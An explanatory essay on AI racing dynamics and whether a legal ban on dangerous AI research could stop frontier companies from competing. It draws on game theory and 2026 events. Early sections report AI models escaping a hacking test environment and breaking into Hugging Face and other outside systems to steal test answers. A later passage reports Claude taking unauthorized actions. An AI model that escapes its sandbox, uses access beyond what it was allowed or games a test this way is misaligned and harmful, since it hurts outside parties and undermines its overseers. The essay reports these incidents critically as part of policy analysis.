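# Can a legal ban on dangerous AI research stop competing companies from racing?

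## The problem and the proposal

A legal ban on dangerous AI research would forbid companies to do certain kinds of AI work and punish any that did it anyway. Leaders of AI companies say that parts of their own research could end in catastrophe, but that any company that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind. A ban would address this problem by stopping them all at once, at least inside the country that passed it.

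### The companies and the research

The competing companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) lead the field, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. In early summer 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each set out their views at length, and all three wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models soon, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

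Much of these companies' work raises no concern. Research is dangerous if the work itself or its results could cause catastrophic harm to people outside the company doing it.

The results that worry the companies most would come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the spring of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People at Anthropic still chose which problems to work on, and the company considers full self-improvement neither present yet nor inevitable.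 It worries about misalignment, the tendency of a model to act in ways its developers did not intend. Today's models rarely do this, but if each generation builds the next, the faults could compound until people lose control of the systems.

Research can also do harm while it is under way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models broke out of the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

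Hugging Face had no part in that test. Neither did the other outsiders that OpenAI's agents hacked, including an Australian government website holding health information, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He called its testing a danger to the public and the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they show on a small scale that people outside an experiment get hurt when it goes wrong.

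Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Drivers can buy from another maker but pedestrians have no such influence, so a maker that thinks only of profit will spend less on brakes than everyone on the road would like. AI companies could underspend on safety by much more, because a major accident might do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Beyond that point, a bigger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so it has little financial reason to guard against the worst cases.

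A catastrophe would harm the companies' own people too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But a company keeps the profits of its research, while people outside it would bear almost all of such a loss.

### The July 2026 petition

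On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need a way to buy time. They also wrote that each company, and each country, "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

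An early count put the petition at 1,171 signatures, and by the start of August the software developer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that xAI was conspicuously missing and reproduced a tally by Andrew Trask comparing signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that tally, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The petition is therefore good evidence of what the leadership will sign, but much weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole.

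The signers wanted the ability to pause later, but did not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, "They don't want a pause." Some individuals went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the whole text understated the danger.

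In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had already explicitly called for a prohibition in an open letter against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Some people doubt that the companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, sees Amodei's proposals as a way to write rules that favor giants because startups can't afford to comply. These suspicions are reasonable, and a good reason to look at what companies stand to gain instead of relying on their statements. But they don't settle whether a ban would work, since a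 law binds companies whether or not they are sincere.

### Why no company stops first

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyse the pressure the signers described. Each decision-maker is a player, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting all gains and losses. An AI company's payoff includes revenue, investment, the ability to hire good researchers, and its own share of the harm from any disaster.

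An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for the players. Suppose every company is doing dangerous research and would prefer that they all stop, but any company that stopped alone would only fall behind. Each company then continues, and the result is an equilibrium that none of them likes.

A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explained in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic concluded that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads.

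The same pressure affects how carefully a company works, as well as whether it continues at all. The result can be a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safeguards because the others do or may, leaving all worse off. Askell and colleagues described how this happens. One company cuts back its safety work to move faster, which raises its chance of finishing first and lowers its rivals' chances, so they cut back too. The companies end up in much the same positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, as Rodriguez pointed out, lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

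The argument for this pressure assumes that being first is worth something, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged. In plenty of industries latecomers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI turned out that way, companies would have less reason to hurry and the case for a law would weaken. A company can also slow down alone, at least briefly. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But the outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and according to Rodriguez the company released it anyway.

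Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not seem to race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces had together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. Supporters of a ban want the law to do something similar for AI, although a ban is much less precise than that combination.

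### The ban and its alternatives

The case for a ban is that a company that stops dangerous research alone loses ground to rivals that continue, but if the law forbids the research to everyone, no company loses ground by stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already warned that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks of AI more acute. In a sequel at the end of November, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He was arguing for audits, mandatory delays and a government power to block training or release, not an outright ban, but the reasoning about rivals is the same.

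A ban on building more powerful AI models need not shut down ChatGPT or other AI systems already in use, although people often assume it would. Businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and scientists could keep studying them. The ban would forgo whatever the forbidden research would have produced, and that loss could be large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

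A ban, or prohibition, is a law that forbids an activity outright and attaches penalties. Governments and companies have gentler instruments to choose from:

- A pledge is a promise to hold back that no law enforces, like the accord on policing themselves that the developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.
- A licence allows the activity to those who meet set conditions, and the authority that grants it can refuse.
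- A tax leaves the activity legal for anyone willing to pay more for it.
- Liability leaves the activity legal and makes the firm pay afterwards for the harm it causes.

Real disputes blur these boundaries a little. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three existing AI safety laws called on the developers to set up a framework for "Mutually Agreed Pacing". That would be a pledge, even though legislators asked for it. According to the National Law Review, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the hacks and wants a court to stop it from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would work almost like a licence requirement for a single company, while Anthropic and Google carried on as before. OpenAI made a related complaint about the California case, that the state had singled it out over a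 problem every major lab has identified. Whether or not that is a good defence, restraining one company leaves the others racing.

The main objection to a ban is that the research would move to where it is legal. A company might relocate, which Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could generally do easily. If it stayed, a foreign rival might take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause for this second reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The signers of the July petition also saw the difficulty, so they wrote of pressure on countries as well as companies and asked for an international effort.

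As of early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the calls for regulation had produced no new law. For a ban to end the race, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The law must outweigh the gain from proceeding. A company that expects billions from forbidden research can treat a small fine as one more expense.
2. The authorities must be able to see breaches. Anthropic expects this to be much harder than with other technologies, since a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses.
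3. The research must not simply move. Models that a company builds abroad could do the same damage at home.

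## The choice each company faces

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to proceed with some dangerous research or abstain. If both abstain, they keep selling their existing models, neither runs the risk, and each gets a payoff of 6. If both proceed, neither pulls ahead and both face the danger, so each gets 3. If only one proceeds, it takes the lead and gets 8. The other falls behind, could still suffer from an accident it did nothing to cause, and gets 0. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their order matters.

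| | B abstains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A proceeds | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A can't control B, so it has to consider both things B might do. If B abstains, A gets 6 by abstaining and 8 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by abstaining and 3 by proceeding. A does better by proceeding either way. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both proceed and get 3 each, though each would have gotten 6 if both had abstained.

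Both companies proceeding is an equilibrium, because a company that switched to abstaining alone would see its payoff drop from 3 to 0. If both abstain, either company can raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by proceeding, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by proceeding whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both abstained than if both proceeded. Promises to abstain don't help much, since each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. In July 2026, Axios described the AI race as the classic case of a prisoner's dilemma.

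### If proceeding alone paid less

Suppose the payoff for proceeding alone falls from 8 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B abstains, A now gets 6 by abstaining and only 5 by proceeding, so it abstains too. Both companies abstaining is therefore now an equilibrium. Both proceeding is still one too, because a company that abstains alone gets 0 instead of 3.

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each company prefers to abstain if the other abstains, and to proceed if the other proceeds, so the result depends on what each expects. Askell and colleagues give a general rule for how much confidence a company needs. If p is the probability that the rival abstains, then with these payoffs abstaining is the better bet when

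6p + 0(1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p)

which works out at p > 3/4. A company that is 70% sure of its rival will still proceed, even though both would rather stop. If abstaining alone were less ruinous, worth 2 instead of 0, anything over 50% would do. Put the 8 back in place of the 5 and the rule gives p > 3, which is impossible for a probability. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough.

### What a company would do if its rivals stopped

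In both games, a company would rather proceed if its rival proceeds, because its payoff is 3 instead of 0. So a company that explains its conduct by pointing to its competitors hasn't shown which game it is playing.

Company leaders' statements about a joint pause don't settle it either. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Dario Amodei said there that he would prefer a slower pace. Transformer concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. But both men were comparing everyone slowing down with nobody slowing down, and the payoffs for those outcomes, 6 and 3, are also the same in both games.

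If a company's rivals had already stopped and it could carry on without punishment, it would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma, for a payoff of 8, but stop in an assurance game. Asking a company what it would do could therefore show which game it faces, but it is hard to get a reliable answer because a company that intended to carry on would have good reason to deny it.

### What makes proceeding alone worth more or less

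The payoff of 8 could come from a lead worth 10 to the company and a 10% chance that its research causes a catastrophe in which it would lose 20. The expected loss is then 2, which leaves 8. If the company put the chance at 25%, the expected loss would be 5 and proceeding alone would be worth 5. The game changes at 20%, where proceeding alone is worth 6. Two companies with the same technology and customers can therefore be playing different games because one of them thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

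A higher risk also lowers a company's payoffs when its rival proceeds. But if one project is enough to cause the catastrophe and a second adds no further risk, the payoffs of 3 and 0 fall by the same amount, so proceeding is still the better response.

A smaller prize has a similar effect to a bigger risk. With the risk back at 10%, a lead worth 7 instead of 10 would also bring the payoff down to 5. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues found the same pattern in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states competing to build superintelligence. The less the winner gains over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to become stable. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favored pausing, because neither side could be confident that racing would win.

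A company's choice also depends on how much of the catastrophe's harm falls on the company itself. Suppose it believes the risk is 25% but would go bankrupt after losing 8. Its expected loss is then only 2, so proceeding alone is worth 8 again, although the danger to everyone else is as large as before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a disaster harms the two firms only by ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

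If companies bore none of the harm, they might not have a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely get 1 each, so they do better if both are unsafe. That changes when unsafe development can wipe out a player's own winnings. Over the whole game, two players who develop safely expect 59 each, while two who develop unsafely expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, they would do better if both developed safely.

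In the two-company example, this would mean a payoff of 7 instead of 3 when both companies proceed. They would then have no reason of their own to want a law, and the only argument for one would be its benefit to people outside the companies.

### When it is better to abstain alone

At the other extreme, a company may prefer to abstain even while its rival proceeds. It will do so only if its own project would add so much to the danger it already faces from the rival's that keeping up isn't worth it. For example, proceeding alone might still be worth 5, but two projects might be so much more dangerous than one that both proceeding is worth −2. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by abstaining and −2 by proceeding. If B abstains, A gets 6 by abstaining and 5 by proceeding. A therefore abstains whatever B does, without needing trust or a law.

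| | Both abstain | Both proceed | Proceed alone | Abstain alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0 | Proceed |
| Assurance game | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| Own risk too high | 6 | −2 | 5 | 0 | Abstain |
| Racing suits both | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Proceed |

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, showed that very small changes in assumptions can turn one of these games into another. In his model, a company that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 and does expected damage r to itself and the same to its rival. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r. When r is 1/4, both companies are better off if both start than if neither does. When r is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each loses 1/2 if both start, but starting is still the better choice whatever the other does.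 When r is 3/2, starting does a company more harm than good, so neither should start. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

The choice becomes an assurance game when a second project adds no danger. This happens if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With r at 3/2, a company whose rival has gone ahead expects to lose 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by staying out, so it joins in. If the rival holds back, the company does better to hold back too. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between this case and one in which the damage from each project adds up fully.

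Conitzer compares this last game to two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone. But if one neighbor lights candles that could burn the whole house down, the other may as well enjoy candles too. This seems a mad way to live, and Conitzer's best explanation is that the neighbors got used to tiny candles that never did any harm before the shops switched to selling only huge ones. AI companies likewise got used to everyone pushing ahead when the models were much weaker.

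### Grace's argument and the disagreement about risk

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks of their field, had questioned the prisoner's dilemma several years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace began with an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost 1 and the side with more of them takes everything the other side owns, worth 10. Building weapons is always the better choice. Grace then added a 50% chance that building AI destroys everyone. A side that builds alone now has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, an average loss of 1, so it does better not to build if the other side doesn't. But if the other side is building, it loses 10 by staying out and an average of 6 by joining in. Each side now does best by matching the other, which makes the race an assurance game.

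With the same payoffs, each side's best choice changes with the chance of destruction. Below 45%, it should build whatever the other side does. Between 45% and 90%, it should copy the other side, and above 90% it should never build. Grace made up the payoffs, so we can't infer anything about real AI from these thresholds, but they show how much the choice depends on an estimate of risk that people usually leave out when they talk about a race.

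Grace also considered safety work that protects the other side. In one scenario, AI built without adequate safety has only a 7% chance of dooming everyone, the rival is putting everything into speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The first side's best choice is then to put everything into safety and lose the race for certain, because it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for the first side to win with none.

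The companies are racing, but that doesn't mean racing is in their interest. Grace made this point in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. In Grace's analogy, a group of champions may be playing chess with great determination, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake.

A company that is mistaken about its interests still races, and its rivals have to deal with it. Suppose company A thinks proceeding alone is worth 5, while company B sees less danger and thinks it is worth 8. B will proceed whatever A does. A knows this, so it proceeds too, because it gets 3 that way and 0 if it stops. A would have preferred to stop, but B's optimism is enough to keep both of them going. Askell and colleagues add that the cautious company has another reason to worry, because it expects more harm if a careless rival gets ahead.

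This kind of disagreement is common. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. These figures may not reflect how divided the people who run frontier developers are. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios, but many people have not internalized them. People can also disagree about the remedy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between players with different beliefs about the cost of safety. Players who think safety costs less also think they need to spend less on it to avoid a disaster.

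Grace agrees that if you know your opponent is mistaken and will race anyway, it doesn't necessarily make sense to stop and hope. But stopping looks much better if you also talk to the opponent and evidence could correct the mistake.

A more pessimistic view is that evidence of danger wouldn't help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when everyone shares the catastrophe and the winner takes nearly all of the prize, a higher risk deters no one. It even widens what the paper calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which players rush ahead although they expect to lose by it. Conitzer's candle example partly explains why. Once your neighbor has lit a candle, you face the same danger whatever you do, so the danger doesn't affect your decision unless your neighbor would stop when you did. The result also depends on second place being worth very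 little, which may not be true of AI.

### More than two companies

The more companies are doing the research, the less any one of them reduces the risk by stopping. Suppose every project has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If only one company is doing the research, stopping reduces the risk from 25% to zero. If one rival carries on, stopping reduces the risk from about 44% to 25%. If four rivals carry on, it reduces the risk only from about 76% to 68%. A company that would stop because of the danger its own work adds, even while one rival carried on, has much less reason to stop while four do.

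Having more rivals also makes it harder for a company to trust that they will all abstain. In the assurance game above, a company had to be more than 75% sure that its one rival would abstain. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome by proceeding, it has to be that sure that all four will abstain. Even if each is 90% likely to abstain and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

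A single optimistic company can therefore restart the race. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) described a similar collapse among people reading by lamplight in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Each person needs 100 watts to read and has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbor's bulb provides half as much light as their own. In a circle, everyone gets 120 watts and keeps their lamp on. In a line, the people at the two ends get only 90, can't read, and switch off. Their neighbors then drop to 90 and switch off too, until nobody can read. An optimistic company is like the person at the end of the line. It resumes racing for its own reasons, and its closest competitor then has to follow.

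Restraint can still be worthwhile when only some companies take part. Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who can gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else carries on. Suppose there are five companies, each loses 3 by abstaining, and each company that abstains adds 1 to the safety of all five. A company that abstains alone ends up 2 worse off. If four abstain, each gains 4 in safety and ends up 1 better off, so k is 4. The fifth company gains 4 and loses nothing. The other four will resent this, but they are still better off than if no company had abstained.

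Sometimes a group gains nothing from restraint unless everyone joins. Schelling's example was whaling, where enough ships hunting without limits can cancel out the restraint of the others. If one reckless AI project could cause the catastrophe by itself, k might equal the number of companies, and a law that missed one of them would achieve very little.

### Wanting a rule for oneself

Schelling's title refers to a puzzle about ice hockey. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who like most players then wore no helmet, suffered a severe brain injury when he was hit with a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't because the other players didn't. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them." Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone thought, but Schelling noted that people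 who watched the Bruins on television knew he hadn't.

A company can consistently and sincerely want a law to forbid something it is still doing. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) noted that hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, yet almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots. Those ballots are better evidence of sincerity than the AI companies' public appeals, because a player gets no credit for how he votes.

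A player who went bareheaded because the others did could have been in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Many players believed that a helmet would make them play worse. Such a player would still want to take his off if everyone else wore one, so he was in a prisoner's dilemma. Others were afraid of looking timid, and they were in an assurance game because that fear disappears when everyone wears a helmet. Schelling noticed that a rule can change the payoffs just by existing, since nobody thinks a baseball player cowardly for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Likewise, a company might find it easier to explain a slowdown to its investors if the law required it.

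Schelling distinguished good outcomes that last on their own once people confidently expect them from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. If AI companies are in an assurance game, a ban could work largely by convincing each company that the others will stop. That isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company gets 6 by stopping with the others and 8 by continuing while they stop, it gains 2 by breaking the law, even if it had asked for that law, unless the penalty takes the gain away.

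## How far companies can hold back without a law

If AI companies could restrain themselves, a ban would be unnecessary. They couldn't in the two-company example, but there each company chose only once, without seeing what the other did. Real companies make the choice repeatedly and watch each other closely, so a company considering whether to race has to take its rival's response into account.

Suppose the two companies play the original game every three months, and each values a payoff 20% less for every round it has to wait. If both always abstain, each gets 6, then 4.8, then 3.84 and so on, which adds up to 30. Suppose also that each abstains until the other proceeds, and then proceeds in every later round. A company that proceeds first gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 20 in total after discounting. Each company therefore does better to keep abstaining, even though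 no law forbids proceeding and each round on its own is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The threat works only if the rival notices the cheating in time. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the company that cheats gets 8 in each of those rounds and 3 in each round after, for a total of 29.8, slightly less than the 30 it would get by abstaining. If the rival takes five rounds, the total is 31.8 and cheating is the better choice. The threat also fails if a short lead is enough to win permanently, because the rival then can't retaliate.

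### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh studied this kind of restraint in a more realistic model of a race. Two firms each choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to some maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

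Racing means that both firms go at top speed, and pacing means that they advance only as fast as safety does. Which of these can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. The danger of a race, expressed as a steady rate of disaster, falls into one of three ranges:

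- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race, and pacing cannot last.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and developing safely means moving at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At the lower boundary, the danger equals what the firms gain by speeding up together, when each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. At the upper boundary, it equals the larger amount a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on.

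In the lowest range, racing suits both firms, and the middle range works like the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then starts racing again. This leaves the firm only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along, but that loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

Their most encouraging result is that, with threats like the one in the repeated game, two firms that can see each other's progress can pace forever if and only if both prefer pacing to racing. The exception is when the danger is so high that a firm would brake anyway. In this model, then, companies that sincerely want to slow down can do so without a law, provided each expects the other to slow down and can quickly see if it doesn't.

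The second condition is a problem for AI companies because much of their progress happens in private. When Fudenberg and Koh hid each firm's newest capabilities until release, a firm could race in secret and build a lead that it kept even after its rival found out. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay before release is short enough. Real delays can be long. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Independent evaluators working inside each company could shorten the time that new capabilities stay hidden by reporting on models before release.

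### What one lab achieves alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, was much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In this model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They keep to that share throughout, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain.

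Gan compared racing with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab. The rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff, which doesn't include anyone else's losses.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | About 20 months at the other two | 57% |
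| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab alone limits its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, which is close to a ban, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it bound every lab. Its rivals slow down somewhat but keep racing. Even when the limit binds every lab, capability research eventually reaches its goal, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than the lab's total at the start.

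The labs race so hard because of what each would lose by waiting. Gan adds up the risk over the whole takeoff period on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The three labs together would accept another month of delay if it took just 0.0025 off the total, which covers the cost of getting their money later. A lab deciding alone wants a reduction of

3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.5 = 0.0825

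or 33 times as much. The first term is three times the cost of waiting, because one lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would. The second and much larger term is the loss of ground to two rivals, where 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything at stake.

These figures rest heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not evidence that racing carries a 75% risk. Gan also chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would cut it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. Halving the value of a head start lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%, even without a rule. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or takeoff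 lasts less than about 13 months, no head-start value would make labs spend the 50% that Gan assumed.

Gan found one other way to stop the race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But a lab that published while the others kept their findings secret would lose its lead, just as it would if it slowed down alone. Foreign rivals could also read the published findings.

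### Why more firms make it harder

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder. With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research. With three, each spends 50%, and with four, 95%, the most the model allows. Each new lab adds a rival to take the prize from and further weakens the effect of any one lab's caution. These figures assume that the total danger at a given research share stays the same as labs join. If every new lab adds its own danger, each may do less research, but the overall risk still rose in Gan's calculations, which covered up to five labs.

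*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, comes to a similar conclusion, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each has more rivals to outpace, so it puts a larger share into speed and a smaller one into safety. Firms may keep going even when they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good, for the same reason as the neighbors in Conitzer's candle example.

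The three economists were more optimistic than Gan about leading by example. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, they expect its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps, win or lose. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main example, the ratio is exactly three, so a small slowdown doesn't change the rivals' choices. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't predict from either model whether Anthropic's example would make Google more or less careful.

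### People and language models in the same race

Real people don't always behave like the players in these models. In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues) compared how seven language models and earlier human participants played the two-player race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. In each round, a player either develops safely and moves 1 step, or develops unsafely, moves 1.5 steps and earns more. The game ends at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front wins 100. But the winner may then lose everything. The probability of this rises with the share of rounds the winner played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

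Over the first five rounds, people developed unsafely 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Claude Opus 5 almost always developed unsafely when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. People's choices varied far more, and the best predictor of them was their opponent's previous move.

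The players' tendency to match each other's moves is mildly encouraging for voluntary restraint, since a threat to respond in kind relies on it. But this means an unsafe move tends to prompt another. Players who fell behind also took more risks.

The language models' choices are much weaker evidence. Models told that their company's executive liked risk played unsafely more often than models told the executive avoided it, by 50 to 98 percentage points. When Pham and colleagues checked whether another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move only 22% of the time. In races with three to five players, unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs changed with that number too, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the idea that more firms make a race more dangerous.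 The disaster in this game also harms only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers and everyone outside the race as well.

### What the companies have done

AI companies have held back several times in 2026. After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September OpenAI dropped plans to release the successor to its model Astra after the new model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). These were short pauses in response to particular problems, and a company acting alone would find it much harder to slow down for longer as a policy.

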